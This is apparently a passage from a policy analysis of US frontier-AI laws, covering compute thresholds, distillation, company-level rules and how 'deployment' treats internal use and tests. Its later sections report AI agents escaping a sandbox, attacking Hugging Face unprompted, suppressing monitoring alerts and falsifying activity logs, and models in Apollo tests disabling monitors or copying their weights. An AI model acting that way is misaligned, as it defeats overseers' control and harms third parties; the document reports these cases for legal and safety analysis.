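Developers can also build strong small models without distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders usually can't verify such statements, because a model's parameters don't show where its training data came from.

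It is unclear whether a distilled model's training compute should include its teacher's. Suppose a student model takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train and learns from the answers of a teacher that took 8 × 10^25. Counting the teacher raises the total from 4 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. Epoch AI raised the same question in its article on GPT-5 and left it open. Counting the teacher in full would also bring trivial cases under the rules, such as a toy model trained on a few thousand answers from Grok 3. New York's distillation test, since dropped, avoided this by excluding student models that cost less than $5 million.

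#### Reinforcement learning

This is Epoch's main explanation for GPT-5. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in later training. In late 2024, researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, which made reinforcement learning far more productive. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer who spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training with the new methods gets the same result as one who spends $200 million and $2 million without them. Epoch warns that the tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

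The effect also appears in capability scores. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

But this departure may be partly temporary. California's law counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, and Epoch cites an estimate that developers are increasing it tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and each later increase would add substantially to the model's total. Epoch thought that such growth could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since been released, but without an estimate of its training compute, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that prediction was right.

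#### More computing at the time of use

A model can also do better by working longer on each question. A model with 49 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 operations for every token it generates. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers takes about 10^14 operations, and writing 100,000 takes about 10^16. No frontier rule counts these operations, because they come after training.

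The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training-compute thresholds could become ineffective, since a user might raise a model from below the threshold to the level of those above it by using more computing to run it. He also argued that the danger may be limited because gains usually level off, and a model of GPT-4's generation given 100,000 times the usual computing probably could not use most of it well. Newer models make better use of extra computing, though, and Ord reproduces a chart on which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase.

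Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6 times.

A legislature can't simply add the computing used to run a model to its training total, because the same model would then fall below the threshold for a customer who asks short questions and above it for one who has it reason for hours. Its developer could not know on the day of release whether the model was covered. Ord suggests that a second, lower training threshold for some systems might make the approach workable.

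### Compute as a first filter

The most common defence of thresholds is that they were never meant to measure danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They treat compute as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and want tests of a model's abilities to supplement it.

Under such a system, a developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would first notify a regulator. Evaluators would then test the finished model to determine whether it needed strong safeguards. If the threshold covered a harmless model, its developer would only face some paperwork and a round of tests. Missing a dangerous model would be a much worse mistake, because nobody would test it.

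A first filter should therefore sit well below the level where danger is likely to begin, and a threshold of 10^26 does not. Epoch's list had 33 models above 10^25 but only two known to be above 10^26, and GPT-5 may have been in between. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-5 by some margin, though it would still have missed DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2. It would also have covered models such as Inflection-2 that nobody now considers dangerous. Lawmakers may have preferred the higher threshold because their rules attach duties directly to it, with no second stage to exempt harmless models.

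A compute threshold works well as a filter for advance notice because a developer can estimate its total training compute before training, apart from some doubt about reinforcement learning. Outsiders have more trouble verifying that total, as the disagreement over GPT-4.5 shows. They can tell that a model is over the threshold if its compute is five or ten times the limit, but they can't tell which side a model is on if it is close.

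How easily developers can game a compute threshold depends on what counts toward it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies several counting rules that would let developers leave out large parts of their work, such as ignoring discarded branches of development. SB 53 appears to leave those branches out, because it counts the compute behind each model separately. The paper recommends counting them, along with data preparation and teacher models, but letting developers exclude openly available resources. That exclusion would exempt a rich company that builds on a published model as well as a start-up that fine-tunes one.

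Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which multiplies the number of training operations by the efficiency of the training method. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations with a method twice as efficient as the baseline would count as 10^26. This accounts for better algorithms in principle, but the efficiency figure would come from the developer's own secret experiments, and a developer near the threshold would have an incentive to report a low one.

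### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the defence of compute thresholds understates their weaknesses. In passages that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, she wrote that nobody knows with much confidence how compute relates to risk, and that the relationship is changing fast. She called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

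GPT-5 and the cheap Chinese models are good evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to judge, because no serious catastrophe has yet tested any of these laws. The duties a threshold triggers also matter. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report, and a developer that has crossed the threshold once must also protect whistleblowers who warn about its smaller models.

Her objection is strongest when only a legislature can change the threshold, as in SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. One alternative is a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In Epoch's median scenario, about 11 notable models would exceed that threshold in 2030, compared with 235 above 10^26 operations, so the regulator's workload would stay steady.

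The relative threshold, however, fails the other two tests badly, because it would depend on a figure that another developer may keep secret. If Grok 4 is the largest run, a tenth of it would be 5 × 10^25 operations, but if the forum's guess for Mythos 5 is right, a tenth would be 1.3 × 10^26. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations could not tell whether the law would cover it, and a rival's larger run could change whether it was covered halfway through training.

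A test of abilities would address Hooker's point more directly because it measures something closer to the risk. But it can't provide notice before training, and outsiders need access to the model to verify the result. Developers could also game the test by running it half-heartedly.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) responds to the same changes by recommending more transparency and a search for new technical bottlenecks to regulate once pre-training is no longer the main one. This is sensible but incomplete, because a transparency law still needs a way to decide who must comply.

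### The California Report

Governor Newsom's working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report warned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, because they "may inadvertently ignore key players". It described training compute as perhaps the "most attractive option" for policymakers.

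The news story *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* gave a different impression. It reported that the final version took a harder line than the March draft and no longer described a pure focus on compute as the best approach. The two accounts are compatible, because compute can be the best single measure and still be a poor one to use alone.

Arnold and Bernardo had made similar points in comments on the draft. Their *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) warned that efficiency gains and distillation could make compute thresholds obsolete, and supported updating them over time. It also agreed with the draft that different policies need different criteria. For instance, a law on hiring discrimination concerns quite different systems and companies from a law on catastrophic risk.

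SB 53 only partly follows the report. It combines compute with a second measure, but that measure is the developer's revenue rather than a property of the model. The start-up in the earlier example, with 3 × 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue, is the sort of key player the report raised concerns about, yet the law exempts it from the framework requirement. The legislature reduced this gap by applying the lighter duties to every frontier developer.

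Revenue does reasonably well on the three practical tests, since a company knows the figure in advance, outsiders can often estimate it, and the affiliate rule makes it hard to disguise. But it only distinguishes among developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. The rules would not cover OpenAI, for example, if all its models stayed at 9 × 10^25 operations.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

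*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes rules that would cover such a company. They argue that frontier laws should apply to large AI developers and not to particular models or uses. Dean Ball, who later called the Hawley–Blumenthal bill a federal veto point, co-wrote the paper before he worked in the White House's science office.

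OpenAI's spending is the best argument for regulating developers by their total research and development spending rather than by the compute used to train each model. Epoch estimates from press reports that OpenAI's computing costs for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run of its flagship model probably shrank. Judged by that run alone, the company would have seemed to be becoming less important. Most of OpenAI's 2024 computing went to experiments, which thresholds for a single model don't count, even though developers use experiments to find the better algorithms that make those thresholds unreliable.

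| What the rule measures | Can a developer game it? | Can outsiders check it? | Does a developer know before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's training compute | Yes, with distillation or discarded branches | Only well away from the line | Mostly |
| Effective compute | Yes, by understating its efficiency | Hardly | Partly |
| A model's tested abilities | Yes, by testing weakly | Only with access to the model | No |
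| A company's total AI computing or spending | Less easily, if affiliates count | Roughly, for the largest companies | Yes |

Verifying computing capacity has become easier at the company level. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Data centres and chip purchases leave traces in permits, satellite images and company accounts, while a single training run leaves almost none. The estimates cover only the largest developers, but a rule that applies only to those companies needs little more.

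Company-level rules can also miss dangerous models, as the California Report described. A small team that distils a leading model, or finds a much cheaper training method, could build something dangerous for a few million dollars and never come near a spending threshold. A per-model threshold of 10^26 operations has the same weakness, so the choice between the two depends on which kind of developer a legislature expects to cause trouble first. A spending threshold could also cover a company that buys enormous numbers of chips to rank advertisements, unless the law defines AI development narrowly.

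Existing rules already combine model-based and company-based regulation. In California, a developer qualifies as a frontier developer because of a single model, and some duties, such as whistleblower protection, then apply to the whole company. The FRONTIER Act goes further by including tests based on AI development spending over 36 months. But it still requires a model above the 10^26 threshold, so a company that spent $12 billion without training such a model would not be covered. Dropping that requirement would bring the bill close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. California's Department of Technology could recommend something similar in the review due on 1 January 2027, since it is required by statute to prefer definitions that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify.

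## How the definitions treat internal use, restricted release and test environments

Frontier laws cover models based on their training compute, and most of the public duties begin when a developer "deploys" a covered model. The meaning of "deploy" is clear enough when a developer opens an API to everyone on the same day. But before such a launch, developers now use their largest models in-house, sell them to a few customers, give outside testers access, and run tests that they occasionally lose control of.

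### Five situations under four definitions

The answers in this table are inferences from the wording of California's SB 53, the two versions of New York's RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938. No court appears to have interpreted any of the four definitions. The table assumes that the developer and model meet each text's other criteria.

| Is this a deployment? | SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2025 text | RAISE Act, as amended | S. 2938 |
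|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use a model for months before release | No | Yes, if they use it for ordinary work | No | No |
| The model goes only to selected customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes with a copy of the model; probably yes through an API |
| An outside evaluator gets access | No, if evaluating that model is the main purpose | No | No, if evaluating that model is the main purpose | Yes with a copy of the model; probably yes through an API |
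| The developer publishes the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model under test acts on outside systems | No | Probably not | No | No |

The columns for SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are identical because New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's definition.

Internal use is harder to separate from deployment than the table suggests. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, and many people who work for a developer aren't its employees. Suppose an outside accounting firm runs the developer's payroll with an unreleased model. Read literally, the law treats this as deployment, because the firm is a third party using the model for something other than testing, and the developer owes a transparency report. The developer would reply that the accountants worked on its behalf and inside its systems, and that nobody would call this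 a release. The purpose of a public report supports that reply better than the wording of the law does.

Under SB 53, a developer could have an unreleased model write software or design a drug, then sell the result for years without deploying the model, because customers receive only the product. New York's 2025 text would have counted this as deployment, since the developer was using the model for something other than research on it.

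### Selected customers and outside testers

OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026 before opening it more widely. SB 53's definition has no minimum number of users, so the transparency report for such a release seems to be due when the first customer gets access. The wider launch doesn't require another report unless the developer has substantially modified the model in between. People who can't use the model yet can still learn from the report what a few organisations already have.

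A developer could try to delay its report by calling its first customers "testers". Executive Order 14409's voluntary scheme, under which federal officials get a model before other trusted partners, illustrates where the line between testing and deployment might fall. Officials who measure the model's hacking ability are evaluating it, so their access is probably not a deployment under SB 53. A bank that joins as a trusted partner and uses the model to find flaws in its own software is a user, even if it also sends back comments.

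The exception for evaluators covers access only for developing or evaluating "the frontier model", meaning the one the outsider receives. Evaluators often use one model to grade another's answers. If a developer lends unreleased model A to an outside laboratory to grade model B, the developer has arguably deployed A, because nobody is evaluating A. New York's 2025 text avoided this gap by also excepting the evaluation of "other frontier models", but the amended law uses California's narrower wording.

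### Weights that leave without a release

All four texts treat publishing a model's weights as deployment. Calling the publication a "research preview" would probably not qualify it for California's exception, since anyone could download the weights and use them for any purpose.

Theft of a model isn't deployment, because the developer hasn't made the model available to the thief. The definition in S. 2938 explicitly covers only "an action taken by" the developer. California doesn't require an incident report on a theft that injures nobody, so a thief could run an unreleased frontier model on a server abroad without the developer owing the state an incident report or a transparency report.

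### The research on internal deployment

The law mostly does not regulate internal use, but several researchers argued in 2025 that some of the worst risks arise there. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, argued that thieves can steal an in-house model, employees can misuse it, and the model itself can act against its developer's wishes. METR therefore wanted companies to test models throughout development, not only in the weeks before a launch.

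Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a much longer study, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, in April 2025. In its first scenario, which concerns loss of control, a company uses a model with the wrong goals for AI research, and the model influences its successors while staff understand less and less of what it does. In the other scenario, a company's internal models get so far ahead of everyone else's that the company gains great economic and political power before outsiders notice.

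Apollo's evidence was mostly indirect. It pointed to companies that already used their own models for programming, and to experiments in which models schemed. In tests from late 2024, Apollo gave several leading models a goal that conflicted with their operators' plans. Some tried to disable a monitoring mechanism or to copy what appeared to be their own weights. Because the researchers had staged these situations, the results showed that the models could behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary company use. Apollo also looked at other dangerous fields, such as pathogen research, where rules apply well before any product reaches a customer.

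The study made several proposals:

- Companies should extend their safety frameworks to internal use, with tests before and during it.
- They should write down which people and which AI systems may use a model, and for what.
- A technical team should monitor that use, under an oversight board.
- Companies should tell selected outsiders, including the government, about important internal deployments.
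- Companies and governments should plan together for emergencies.

SB 53 adopted a version of the first and a weak version of the fourth, through the framework it requires and the confidential summaries that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). It has no counterpart to the usage policy or the oversight board, although a company could promise both in its framework.

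The events of 2026 have made the argument about control much stronger, especially the more than 80 losses of control mentioned in California's complaint against OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. These cases provide very little evidence about Apollo's other scenario, the concentration of power, which remains a forecast.

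Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that transparency laws should focus less on deployment and more on unreleased models. They expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. The gap between internal and public models may also widen as companies use AI to speed up their research. If so, the government would learn less each year about what the best models can do from a law that applies only after release.

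### Whether rules on internal use would burden research

The main objection to such rules is that internal use is hard to separate from research. A company may produce a new version of a model every week for four months before choosing one to release. If each version needed a risk report before an engineer could try it, the company would write about 17 reports for one product. Most versions would differ only slightly from the last, and the reports would take up staff time that could have gone to testing.

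New York's 2025 text excluded training and evaluation from the definition of deployment, apparently to avoid obstructing safety research. To find out how well a model can hack, evaluators may have to turn off the safeguards that normally make it refuse, since otherwise they would be measuring the safeguards instead of the model's ability. A rule that allowed internal use only with every protection in place would stop them from learning what the protections have to prevent.

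Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting is a burden and suggest ways to reduce it. Companies could report on a regular schedule instead of for each version or launch. METR has favoured this approach because it removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release. A company dealing with an incident could send a short notice first and the details later. It could also report minor problems as anonymised totals.

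They also warn against requiring a report only when the company has carried out a risk assessment, because the company can then comply more easily by carrying out fewer assessments. SB 53 and New York's amended law both have this weakness. They require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use but set no minimum for what an assessment must contain. A large developer can't skip the subject, since its framework must describe how it assesses these risks, but it can commit to only a brief assessment.

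The objection is strong against a rule that makes researchers wait for approval or document every version, but much weaker against the summary California already requires every three months.

The two states differ on which reports officials can share. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to AGORA's copy. That list omits internal-use summaries, so OES has no express power to share them. New York's new office can send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, according to the State Senate's text. California's omission protects companies' plans better, but it could also keep a warning from the federal agencies best able to act on it. Arnold and Llerena criticised restrictions of this kind because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely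 source of information that matters to national security.

### The model OpenAI paused in July 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an internally deployed model designed for long tasks after the model got out of its restricted environment and posted to a public website. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, mentions both this episode and the larger one that OpenAI announced a day later.

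"Internally deployed" is an industry phrase and doesn't settle whether the model was deployed in the legal sense. SB 53's wording suggests it was not, because people who read the model's post could not use the model. The same goes for New York's amended law, which had not taken effect, and for S. 2938, which is only a bill. Under New York's 2025 text, it would have been a deployment if OpenAI's staff were using the model for ordinary work, but not if they were testing it.

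The episode was probably not a reportable incident in California either. There is no public report that the model injured anyone, so of the four kinds of incident, only deception of the developer could apply. If OpenAI's model was doing ordinary internal work at the time, the law's exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception would not apply. But according to the public account, the model exceeded its limits, which is different from misleading its developer. The state would also have to show that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

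The Associated Press reported OpenAI's later disclosure that agents could suppress monitoring alerts. That disclosure looks like a better candidate, though the question of catastrophic risk would remain.

No report to the state about the paused model is publicly known. OpenAI may have covered the model in an internal-use summary, since it was in internal use, but those summaries and individual incident reports are confidential.

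### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was internally testing how well its agents could hack, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

#### Whether it was a deployment

Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI afterward. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, stated that OpenAI had "released an experimental artificial intelligence model". This is not what "deploy" means in the frontier laws, although "released" may be fair in ordinary English because the agents did reach the internet.

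Under SB 53, a model is deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party for use. Hugging Face was certainly a third party, and the agents used its systems, but it never had use of OpenAI's model, so this was not deployment. It was not deployment under S. 2938 either, because OpenAI took no action to give anyone access.

New York's 2025 text is a closer case because it counted the developer's own use as deployment. But it made an exception for evaluation, and OpenAI was using the models to evaluate them. A prosecutor could argue that the attack itself was not part of an evaluation. However, the exception seems to depend on the developer's reason for using the model, and that reason didn't change when the agents misbehaved.

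CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two models, one unreleased and one that OpenAI identified as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, it had to publish a transparency report at release, and using the model in a later internal test didn't require a new report.

#### Whether California required a report

KQED reported that SB 53 covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Both claims overstate the law's limits. Deception of the developer can count as an incident even if no one is injured, and the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception.

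Arnold and Llerena found each part of the deception category uncertain. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its evaluation with stolen information. But the models might also have used every available means to finish their task without trying to hide anything. They thought the state had the better argument on the exclusion for tests, because the evaluation measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to elicit deception.

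They mainly doubted whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They added that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so under a loose reading almost any advance would count as a material increase in risk.

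There is a reasonable argument on the other side. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The Hugging Face attack involved both, so it was the kind of conduct the legislature feared, on a smaller scale. A full-scale incident would be reportable under another category, so the deception category adds something only if it covers conduct well short of a catastrophe.

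California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month, METR published findings that included evidence that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes the case for deception considerably stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July or when Snow testified. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain which part of the definition this incident failed to meet.

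It would also matter when OpenAI discovered the deception. OpenAI had publicly connected the attack to its own test by 21 July, so a report on an incident discovered by then would have been due by 5 August. If OpenAI learned of the falsified logs only from METR, the 15-day reporting period would have run into September.

All of this assumes that at least one of the models involved was a frontier model. That is very likely, but OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures that would prove it.

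#### Whether the state received one

No critical safety incident report from OpenAI about the attack is publicly known. Snow's statement was about the threshold, and OpenAI could still have filed a report because developers can report events even when they aren't required to. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED did not name the agencies.

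The Attorney General's actions suggest that the state had little information. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that he served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. His complaint says OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office.

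He might not have learned much more from a mandatory report. SB 53's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena had harder questions, such as how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did not answer all of these either. OpenAI limited it to 18 days of activity, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local.

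Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

SB 53 may still apply to the attack because OpenAI must follow its published framework whether or not it deploys a model or has an incident to report. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If he proved this and the policies were part of the published framework, OpenAI would have violated SB 53.
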